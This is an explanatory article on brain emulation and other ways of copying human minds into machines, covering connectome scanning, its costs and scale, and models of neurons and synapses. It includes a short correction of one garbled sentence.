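# Artificial intelligence copied from human minds: brain emulation, imitation, and the people who are copied

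## What it means to copy a human mind into a machine

Some approaches to human-like artificial intelligence (AI) start with a record of one person, or of very many people. Engineers use the record to build software that does some of what those people do. How much the software can do depends a good deal on which record they use.

An accountant with thirty years' experience might know which clients tend to hide bad news, and she might often be able to tell that figures are wrong before she can say why. Developers could copy four things about her into a machine: the structure of her brain, its activity, her words and actions, and the know-how she can state.

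Her brain contains more than eighty billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Each neuron receives signals from others, some of which excite it and some of which inhibit it. When the combined excitation passes a threshold, the voltage across the cell's membrane rises sharply and falls again within milliseconds. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the neuron's output fibre to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and excites or inhibits the next cell. Learning changes synapses, so what she learned in thirty years of accounting is presumably stored largely in them. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

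A connectome of the accountant would therefore hold the wiring that her experience left behind, but it would lack much of what determines how that wiring works. The electron microscopes used for such maps pick up very little about the receptors, ion channels and other molecules that set how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Nobody can yet reliably infer how a circuit behaves from its structure alone. The map also can't show the brain in action, because anatomists make it by preserving and slicing the brain after the accountant has died.

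Activity recordings show the neurons of a living brain at work. But quite different sets of connections can produce the same recorded spikes, so a recording often isn't enough to identify the circuit that produced them. It also captures only what the brain did while the equipment was running. If the person didn't think about a tricky tax case from 2009 during that time, the recording will contain little or nothing about it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and in humans the electrodes reach only tiny patches of brain, in clinical settings.

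Her words and actions are far easier to get, since emails, spreadsheets, phone calls and mouse clicks are mostly digital already. They show what she decided, less often why, and contain nothing about cases that never came up. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates in a footnote that a recording of a person's experiences and actions over a whole lifetime comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, each with its own strength, scattered among some 10^22 possible connections. That leaves fewer than two bits per synapse to specify both its strength and its location, so the recording can't determine the brain. It might still determine how she behaves at work. The bit count doesn't settle that question, because an employer who wants the books closed doesn't need a copy of her synapses.

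The last kind of record is what she can explain in checklists, a training manual, or answers to an interviewer. It is the most compact, and another accountant can check it, but it leaves out whatever she does without being able to say how, which may be most of the job. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, wrote that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, and only partly from books. AI researchers had already tried relying on what people can explain when they built expert systems, programs that imitate conscious reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, wrote that such programs could match well-trained people at diagnosis, but that one of them would probably prescribe an antibiotic if given the symptoms of a broken car.

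### Simulation and emulation

Researchers who want to copy brains distinguish simulation from emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal processes that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation whole-brain if it covers at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

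They illustrate the difference with a diary. Suppose an engineer trains a language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, on the accountant's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains much less information than it would take to specify her brain, so the model does well on questions that resemble the diary and tends to fail on unfamiliar ones.

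This is a thought experiment, because no human emulation exists to compare with the model. It also makes emulation look slightly more accurate than it would be. People often misremember their childhoods, and a faithful emulation would repeat their mistakes. But it would only reproduce false memories she already had, whereas the diary model would have added a new one.

Sandberg and Bostrom, whose distinction the 2025 survey adopts, also offer a mathematical version. Let a system have a state x that changes at each step by a rule f, under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into visible output O:

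x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the first if each state of the original can be paired with exactly one state of the copy so that F and f are the same rule under that pairing. This extra condition is needed because a sufficiently complex G could produce the right outputs even if F worked differently from f.

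A copied brain probably can't pass the strict test, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which is that the copy's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, the emulated accountant's Tuesday email can differ from the one the original would have written, as long as the original might have written it.

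An emulation isn't necessarily a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured against the biological brain, and a crude emulation could easily do accounting worse than a well-made simulation. A behavioural copy, which engineers build from records of what people say and do rather than from their brains, is a simulation in this sense. That limits what one should expect of it in unusual situations, though how often those come up in accounting is a separate question.

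### What emulation assumes

Hanson compared emulation to porting, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how the program works. Likewise, engineers could run an accountant's brain without knowing how it does accounts, if they had a good enough model of each small unit of the brain and a record of every unit's state and connections.

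Brain emulation assumes that the right causal organisation is enough to produce a mind's abilities. If the parts of the copy affect one another as the neurons did, the copy should have the original's memory, judgement and skill, whatever the parts are made of. Philosophers call the general view functionalism. Building an emulation on this view relies on some assumptions about brains that could turn out to be wrong.

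One of these is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the finer workings matter only for their overall effect. Computers have such a level, so an engineer can reproduce what a chip does by following the bits and ignoring the details of the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large swirls without computing the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain is like turbulence in this respect.

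In one experiment, stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, which raises the worry that very small events can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Hanson is optimistic because physics is local and brain states are stable against small disturbances, which should guarantee that an adequate model exists, even if it is hard to find. The experiment seems to show that single cells can matter, which researchers working on emulation already assume, but it leaves open whether single molecules do.

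*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "The experiment shows that single cells can matter, which emulators already assume, and leaves open whether single molecules do."*

In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, most experts guessed that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Nobody has settled the question since. The body is a further complication. Hanson expected that an emulation without some connection to the world would probably go mad.

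Nothing so far requires a view on whether the copy feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation, starting with a parts list of the brain and rising to a copy that can do a person's job. They judge that emulation up to that level needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. To hold that the copy has experiences, one must also assume that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Whether the copy would be the accountant herself is a further question. The philosopher John Searle has argued that replacing a brain with artificial parts would gradually remove conscious experience, but someone who agrees with him can still expect the emulated accountant to do her job.

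### From Moravec's surgeon to language models

The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined synthetic replacements for brain cells in 1929, and stored minds appeared in science fiction from the 1950s. Moravec described a procedure for moving a mind into a computer in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that behaves like the clump and wires the program in. The patient presses a button to switch between the cells and the program, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the cells and goes on to the next clump, until the whole mind runs on a computer. In Moravec's later version, the surgeon works downwards in layers.

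Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation was unlikely to begin this way, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly. Their roadmap concentrates on slicing and imaging a preserved brain, interpreting the images, and running the resulting model. The field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

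Hanson's 1994 essay asked what would follow economically if workers became software that anyone could copy. He assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI, because designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks there is, and he called the scenario "rather likely". Instead, companies trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models learned to write, program and give advice without anyone spelling out those skills. These models are de novo AI, meaning AI whose design doesn't come from a brain scan. They still resemble Hanson's porting in that their makers obtained human abilities without first understanding how those abilities work, although the makers copied the writing of millions of people rather than any one person's mind.

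### The serving hand and the commanding brain

A machine with the accountant's skills could be a second accountant with wishes of her own, or a tool that does accounts. The novelist Charles Stross drew this contrast in his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, which disputes the expectation of runaway machine intelligence. He argued that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and lasted because it helped primates survive. He expected machines to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", because people who pay for a machine want work from it and will leave out the need for sleep, the laziness and the private motives. For example, he did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination.

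Prosthetic intelligence is a name for human-like ability that people use as a tool or stand-in, as they would an artificial limb. In *The Inverted Matrix*, the computer scientist Thomas Dean describes a personal AI as a "cognitive prosthesis" that would handle legal documents, insurance forms and appointments, while people kept the decisions that depend on their values.

Brain emulation is poorly suited to automating a job. Engineers who can run a brain without understanding it don't know which parts to leave out, so an emulated accountant would still get bored, have loyalties and want holidays. An employer who only needs the accounts done would do better with a behavioural copy.

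Stross's argument about what people will want is weaker as a forecast of what they will get. Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that we can infer little from such preferences about when AI will appear, how fast it will improve or whether emulations will come first. A reader of Stross's essay objected more bluntly, volunteering to build a self-directed machine and saying that plenty of people would do so tomorrow if they could.

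Stross kept to his view in *dude you broke the future* (2018), where he compared the new self-optimizing tools to a Boeing 737, which is not much like a seagull. The comparison suits language models less well because they learn from what people wrote, while engineers did not build the 737 from recordings of seagulls. The writing that the models learn from covers what people want as well as what they know.

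## Scanning a brain down to its synapses

To copy the accountant's brain and not just her writing, engineers would first need her connectome. Nobody has made one for the whole brain of a human or any other mammal. Laboratories have made complete ones for worms and flies, using much the same procedure each time. They preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into thin slices or swell it, and photograph all of it through a microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the pictures, and people correct its mistakes.

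### Why a living brain won't do

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output spikes, can be as thin as about 50 nanometres, and some run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing these structures requires a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel.

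Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. It covers the whole brain of a living person, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Even a fine fMRI voxel, one millimetre on a side, has the volume of 10^15 voxels that are 10 nanometres on a side. Light microscopy has finer resolution, and researchers have used it to record about a million neurons at once in the cortex of live mice. But brain tissue scatters light, so individual cells blur below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. An ordinary light microscope also can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is several times the width of a thin axon.

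Dead tissue avoids most of these limits. A laboratory can cut it up, stain it and keep it under a microscope for years.

### Preserving and cutting

Preservation begins as the animal dies. Technicians pump a fixative, such as formaldehyde, through its blood vessels. The fixative links proteins together so that the cells keep their shape instead of decaying. It also stops the spikes and chemical signals passing between cells and kills any cells still alive, so nobody can revive the brain even before it is cut.

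For electron microscopy, the technicians then soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out, and slice it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper, describes how a team cut the brain and nerve cord of one female fruit fly into 7,010 sections, each 45 nanometres thick, and collected them on film-coated tape. A torn or missing section interrupts every axon that crossed it, and such defects are a main cause of later tracing errors.

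Some laboratories photograph the face of a block of tissue, remove the top 5 to 20 nanometres with a beam of ions, and photograph the new surface. This gives finer detail in depth than cutting and keeping sections, but it destroys the tissue, so no one can image it again. Laboratories must first cut large brains into slabs about a millimetre thick, and smooth slabs get harder to cut as the brain gets bigger.

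### Electrons or swollen tissue

An electron microscope fires electrons at the tissue and forms an image from those that pass through or bounce back. It can resolve far finer detail than a connectome needs, but it is slow, so manufacturers split the beam. The best machines scan with 91 beams at once and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a sustained rate of 100 to 200 million voxels a second, after allowing for sample changes and breakdowns. An advanced microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million.

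The resulting greyscale images show membranes, synapses and even vesicles, the 40-nanometre packets in which a synapse stores its neurotransmitter, but little molecular detail.

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges the sample instead of improving the microscope. Technicians form a gel inside a slice of fixed brain, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick. They unfold the tissue's proteins to loosen it, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretches the tissue with it. If a slice swells to 24 times its original length, details 15 nanometres apart end up 360 nanometres apart, and a standard light microscope can separate them. Uneven swelling distorts the map, which remains a problem for large pieces of tissue.

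The best evidence that swollen tissue can yield a connectome comes from LICONN, a method its developers demonstrated in 2025 on pieces of mouse cortex and hippocampus. They reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They traced the neurons with electron microscopy software, proofread the result, and achieved accuracy similar to that of electron microscopy.

They could also attach fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins in the same tissue. The antibodies showed which synapses excite and which inhibit. They also marked gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells and are often hard to find with electron microscopy. A neural network then learned to use the structural images alone to predict where some synaptic proteins were, which could reduce the number of staining rounds needed.

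LICONN is slower than the best electron microscopes. It recorded about 17 million voxels a second, so imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. But the developers used a standard, fairly cheap microscope whose optics limited the speed, so faster optics should help. If emulation turns out to need molecular detail, LICONN looks more promising than electron microscopy, although this trial was very small. Researchers using other protocols have labelled around 20 proteins in expanded tissue, which is only a small part of what a synapse contains.

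### Tracing and proofreading

Software first has to align the images. In the best cases, it now leaves only 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. But an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, so at that rate it would cross about 30 misaligned pairs, any of which might break the trace.

The next step is to work out which voxels belong to the same cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's flood-filling networks, which start at a single voxel and find all the others that belong to the same object. This produces a three-dimensional shape for each neuron, and other networks detect the synapses between them. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces. It can also merge two neurons into one, which would give an emulated neuron its neighbour's connections.

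People fix these errors by hand, and the time this takes varies enormously between species. A pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the mouse cortex, is among the hardest to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 40 hours of proofreading for the local branches of its axon alone, which comes to $400 at $10 an hour. Fruit fly neurons take much less time. The map of the male fly's central nervous system took 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project. That is about half an hour per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

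Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) report in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that this correction work has become the main cost of making a connectome. They found that simple measures of the whole network level off predictably as corrections accumulate, so a team can estimate when it has done enough. This is useful to someone studying how circuits work in general. It would reassure the accountant less, because a network can have the right overall statistics and still lack a connection that one of her memories depended on.

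Software can increasingly correct its own mistakes. Google's PATHFINDER system generates many ways of joining the fragments, and a second network identifies which of the resulting shapes look like real neurons. On high-quality images, it raised proofreading throughput 84-fold. The same gain would cut the mouse neuron's 40 hours to about half an hour, but the system has yet to do as well on other kinds of data. Google has since made the system faster and more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to its training data.

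Protein barcoding would make much of the tracing unnecessary. Researchers use viruses to carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the neurons of a living animal, and each neuron makes its own random combination. After the animal dies, antibodies reveal the combination in each fragment of a neuron. Software can then match two pieces of an axon even if the section between them is missing.

With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25 possible codes, or about 33.5 million. A human brain has more than 80 billion neurons, so thousands would share each code. But sharing a code mostly causes trouble when the neurons also connect to each other. If a neuron connects to about 4,000 others, the chance that one of them has the same code is 4,000 in 33.5 million, or about 1 in 8,400. Across the whole brain, that gives roughly 10 million ambiguous neurons, though their positions would help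 tell many of them apart.

Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. Viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells, and the markers can spread unevenly within a cell, so the far end of an axon seems to carry a different code from the cell body. E11 Bio, a research organisation set up to work on the problem, hopes to barcode whole mammalian brains. The accountant would also have to accept the viruses while she was alive, because dead neurons don't make proteins.

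### The maps so far

The largest maps by volume are of mammals, but only the worm and fly maps are complete.

| Brain or piece of brain | Published | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | Complete |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 | Complete |
| Female fruit fly brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 140,000 | Complete and proofread |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | Complete and proofread |
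| Larval zebrafish (Fish1) | 2025 | 187,053 cell bodies, not all of them neurons | Traced by software, proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre (MICrONS) | 2025 | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread at release |

The biologists who made the worm map traced every branch by hand and combined the wiring of several animals. A map of a whole adult fly brain came nearly forty years later. A laboratory took 21 million images for FlyWire, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* compares the resulting map with the larger male one, which appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026.

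The male map includes an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint on the map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, that seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres. With a complete map of each sex, researchers can begin to measure how much wiring differs between individuals, which anyone hoping to copy a particular individual would need to know.

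Zebrafish are vertebrates with small, transparent larvae. A team at Harvard and Google imaged one seven-day-old larva with light and electron microscopes, and used genetic labels to mark excitatory and inhibitory cells. *Fish1* (2025), the accompanying paper, reports about 40,000 neurons labelled this way and 30 million synapses. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread zebrafish map as upcoming. Google has also released a preliminary dataset that combines one larva's neural activity with its wiring.

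Surgeons removed the human fragment during an operation for epilepsy. It is about 0.00007% of a brain, yet its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software found about 150 million synapses in them. Expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the tracing.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron, in 2025 prices, has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. These figures cover everything from preparing the sample to proofreading. The comparison slightly overstates the progress, because a mammal's neurons are larger and more tangled than a baby fish's. As the mouse example showed, correcting part of a single difficult neuron can cost $400.

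*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, projects the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be a hundredfold fall in about five years, whereas the earlier 165-fold fall took roughly forty. Systems like PATHFINDER could conceivably reduce the cost of proofreading that much, but the tissue would still need cutting and imaging.

### The attempt on a whole mouse

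A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in 500 cubic millimetres. Twenty 91-beam electron microscopes, each continuously recording 200 million voxels a second, would need about four years to image it. The main programme working towards a map is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2023 and which should last ten years. The BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says the programme aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a lower-resolution one of the human brain.

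Researchers next planned to map 10 cubic millimetres from around the mouse hippocampus, about 2% of the brain and ten times the largest volume mapped so far. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two Harvard-led grants for this work, together worth more than $4 million, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist on the project, had expected it to show that "shortly we can scale up to the whole-mouse-brain level". The teams looked for university money to cover the funding gap and considered moving a grant to another institution.

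The wider programme has survived. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* funding call lists an application deadline in February 2027, and the programme's coordination centre has a grant running to the end of 2029, according to HigherGov, which tracks federal awards. But the maps haven't grown much. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, from early 2026, gives about one cubic millimetre as the upper limit for imaging at synaptic resolution. In its September announcement, Google looked ahead to mapping only a portion of the mouse brain. A whole-mouse connectome was therefore still a plan in late 2026, and the 10-cubic-millimetre trial had not yet shown that the methods scale.

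### How long a human brain would take

A human brain occupies about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. A cubic millimetre contains 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 voxels of 10 nanometres, which is 10^15. The whole brain therefore comes to

1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^21 voxels.

At 150 million voxels a second, the middle of the range for multi-beam electron microscopes, one microscope would need 8 × 10^12 seconds, or roughly 250,000 years, to image the brain's 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. Finishing within a year would take 250,000 microscopes running day and night. At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), or about a seventh of the world's digital storage in 2025. Existing compression methods can shrink such images up to 128-fold, so storage is less of an obstacle than it looks.

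Scanning time depends heavily on resolution. A voxel size of 20 nanometres, at the coarse end of what researchers consider workable, would cut the number of voxels by a factor of eight and the time to about 32,000 machine-years. An X-ray consortium called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain at 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, at which a brain would take a little over two years. The images would show where cells lie and where the long fibres run, but not individual synapses.

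Faster optics could make a similar difference while still showing the synapses. LICONN's voxels are somewhat larger than 10-nanometre cubes, so a human brain would need only about 5 × 10^20 of them. At LICONN's present 17 million voxels a second, imaging them would take about 900,000 machine-years. A microscope that recorded a billion voxels a second from the same swollen tissue would cut that to about 16,000 machine-years, so 16,000 microscopes could finish in about a year.

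Nobody has built that combination. Light microscopes have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. Labeling more proteins would require extra rounds of staining, which would also multiply the time. Even under optimistic assumptions, the work would need something like a large factory, which helps explain why Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that the human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

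### Whether preserved tissue keeps memories

Even a perfect scan of the accountant's brain would be of little use if the fixative had destroyed what she knew. The evidence that fixatives preserve the wiring is good. The images of the female fly's brain and nerve cord show the neurons and the gaps at their synapses, which are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Learning also causes physical changes at this scale. Synapses can change within minutes, and neurons grow and withdraw branches over days or weeks. If long-term memories consist mainly of which neurons connect and how large their synapses are, well-preserved tissue should still contain them.

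Work on the elephantnose fish supports the idea that a static map can help explain learning. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the fish's hindbrain, in a circuit that learns to predict sensory signals. The team had to combine the map with other information to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Explaining how a circuit learns falls short of reading what a particular fish has learned.

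The main doubt is about molecules, since two synapses of the same size may have different receptors and so differ in strength. With LICONN, antibodies could still bind to several synaptic proteins in their original places after fixation and swelling, so at least some molecular information survives even when an electron microscope can't detect it. But the swelling unfolds proteins, so it could erase a memory that depended on their shape. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that only experiments will show whether an emulation needs such details.

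The timing of death also matters, because a brain without blood starts to deteriorate within minutes. Researchers can have the fixative ready when they kill a laboratory animal, and the human fragment came straight from an operating theatre, but most people die without such preparation. A scan that misses something important may also be impossible to repeat. If researchers burned the accountant's brain away layer by layer and learned ten years later that they should have labelled another receptor, they would have no tissue left to label.

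## Turning a wiring diagram into a model that runs and learns

Suppose a laboratory had scanned and proofread the accountant's whole brain. It would have a table with a row and a column for every neuron, and each entry would give the number of synapses that one neuron makes onto another. To run the table as a program, someone has to decide how each neuron responds to incoming signals. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) points out that the table lacks much of what determines this response, including the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the neurons.

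### What synapse counts leave out

The number of synapses between two neurons gives a modeller only a rough first estimate of how strongly they are connected. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that Markram and colleagues, working with slices of rat cortex, found that the response of one neuron to another varied 20-fold between pairs and was only weakly related to the number of synapses. Using simulations, they traced most of the variation to release probability, the chance that a spike makes a synapse release its transmitter. This is a problem for anyone working from a scan, because release probability is hard to measure directly at single synapses, as *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) explains.

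The size of a synapse is a better clue to its strength. Holler and colleagues combined recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that size reliably predicted strength, which Zanichelli and colleagues call a landmark result. Larger synapses also have more receptors, according to earlier studies cited in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*.

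Size doesn't reveal the type of receptor, though. In flies, the transmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model from the fly connectome and assumed that glutamate always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, the rate of false positives in one set of predictions rose from 1% to 16%.

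How the neurons behave matters as well. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) proves a theorem about networks in which signals never loop back. If the neurons can respond in any way that a fairly permissive model allows, then for every such network, however deep, there is a two-layer network that performs exactly the same computation. Without knowing how the neurons respond, one therefore can't use a network's depth to rule out any computation. Brains are full of loops, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

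### Stepping two neurons through time

Most models built from connectomes use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the version that Shiu and colleagues used, two equations describe each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and V_rest is the voltage at which it settles without input, −52 millivolts (mV). The variable g is the total input from other neurons, also in millivolts. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly the voltage responds, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. The term −(v − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest.

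When a spike arrives, the program adds 0.275 mV to g for every synapse in the connection, or subtracts it if the sending neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 mV. The program then resets v to −52 mV and holds it there for 2.2 milliseconds. The neuron's spike reaches the next neuron after 1.8 milliseconds.

Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B. A spike from A adds 27.5 mV to g, which gradually raises B's voltage. In the first millisecond the voltage rises by 27.5/20, or about 1.4 mV, and g loses a fifth of its value. The table repeats this arithmetic in one-millisecond steps, with a second spike from A arriving 10 milliseconds after the first.

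| Milliseconds since first arrival | Input g (mV) | B's voltage v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | First spike arrives |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 5 | 9.0 | −47.9 | |
| 9 | 3.7 | −47.5 | Voltage peaks |
| 10 | 30.5 | −47.5 | Second spike arrives |
| 11 | 24.4 | −46.2 | |
| 12 | 19.5 | −45.3 | |
| 13 | reset | past −45, then −52 | B fires |

One spike takes B about two-thirds of the way to its threshold, and two close together make it fire. B would not fire if the two spikes arrived 20 milliseconds apart, or if they kept their original timing but each synapse were a fifth weaker. An error in a synapse's strength can therefore remove a spike, although in a real brain B would have many other inputs that might make up for it.

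### What more detailed neurons need from the scan

In the integrate-and-fire model, the programmer simply declares that a spike happens at −45 mV. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which two physiologists derived from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, produces the spike from the ion channels that cause it:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, V is its voltage and I is the input current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a leak. Each g is now a maximum conductance, meaning how easily that current flows when all the channels are open, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows its own equation.

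A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected pieces and solves such equations for each piece. It can reproduce a spike that starts in one branch and never reaches the cell body. Some have thousands of compartments, but two to five may be enough in many situations.

| Model | What it follows | What the scan has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage per neuron, plus its input | Synapse counts, and whether each neuron excites or inhibits |
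| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable, which allow bursts of spikes | The same, and enough about the cell type to choose four parameters |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | A voltage and the state of the ion channels | The amount of each kind of ion channel in each neuron |
| Multi-compartment | The same for every piece of the neuron | The neuron's shape, the position of each synapse, and how the channels vary between branches |

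An electron microscope already records the shapes of neurons and the positions of their synapses, so dividing a neuron into compartments requires little extra data from the scan. Ion channels are much harder to measure because counting them requires molecular labels. A model that tracked individual atoms would be infeasible, since even powerful computers can simulate only a few microseconds of the motion of an ion channel's atoms, and channels often take milliseconds to open. Such simulations may still help researchers choose parameters for simpler models.

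### Fitting the missing numbers

Modellers can try to use recordings of neural activity to infer values that the scan doesn't supply. They choose some values, run the model, compare its activity with the recording, and adjust the values until the two agree. People used to do this by hand. Genetic algorithms, which make new sets of values from the best earlier ones, automated the search. Some newer simulators calculate how each value contributed to the error and adjust that value accordingly, much as engineers train neural networks.

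Modellers can also train a network on a task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave a network the fly's wiring and trained its unknown parameters so that it could detect motion. They found that this strategy is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, which is how brains are generally wired.

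A model can fit the recorded spikes well even if its values are wrong. Doubling both the strength of neuron A's synapses onto neuron B and the distance from B's resting voltage to its threshold would leave the timing of B's spikes unchanged. Synapse strength and B's sensitivity therefore can't be determined separately from the spikes alone.

Real brains show the same thing, which biologists call degeneracy. A small circuit in crabs and their relatives produces a steady rhythm, yet *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* reports that measured components of the same identified neurons vary two- to six-fold between animals. One response is to estimate the whole range of values consistent with the data, rather than a single best answer. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for doing this and applies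 it to a crab circuit with 31 unknown parameters.

Stimulating chosen neurons narrows the range. Suppose neurons B and C always fire together, just before D. Either might be driving D, and more hours of the same recording won't show which. If an experimenter makes B fire alone and D stays silent, B alone isn't enough to drive D. In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel and then switch them on or off with light, in some cases one cell at a time. In patch clamping, they seal a glass pipette onto a cell and can inject a known current. A current that raises B's voltage by 8 mV would make B fire if its threshold is 7 mV above rest but not if it is 14 mV above, two possibilities that the recorded spikes alone can't distinguish.

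Patch clamping reaches only a few cells at a time, and optogenetics can't currently be used for this purpose in living people. Optogenetics would require giving the accountant gene therapy throughout her brain and finding a way to get light deep inside it.

### How much of a brain researchers can record

Calcium imaging, the main way to record very many neurons at once, uses a protein that glows when calcium enters a firing neuron. Researchers have used it to record from about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half of the worm's neurons. They have also recorded about a million neurons at once in mouse cortex, but that is only 1 to 2% of the mouse's brain.

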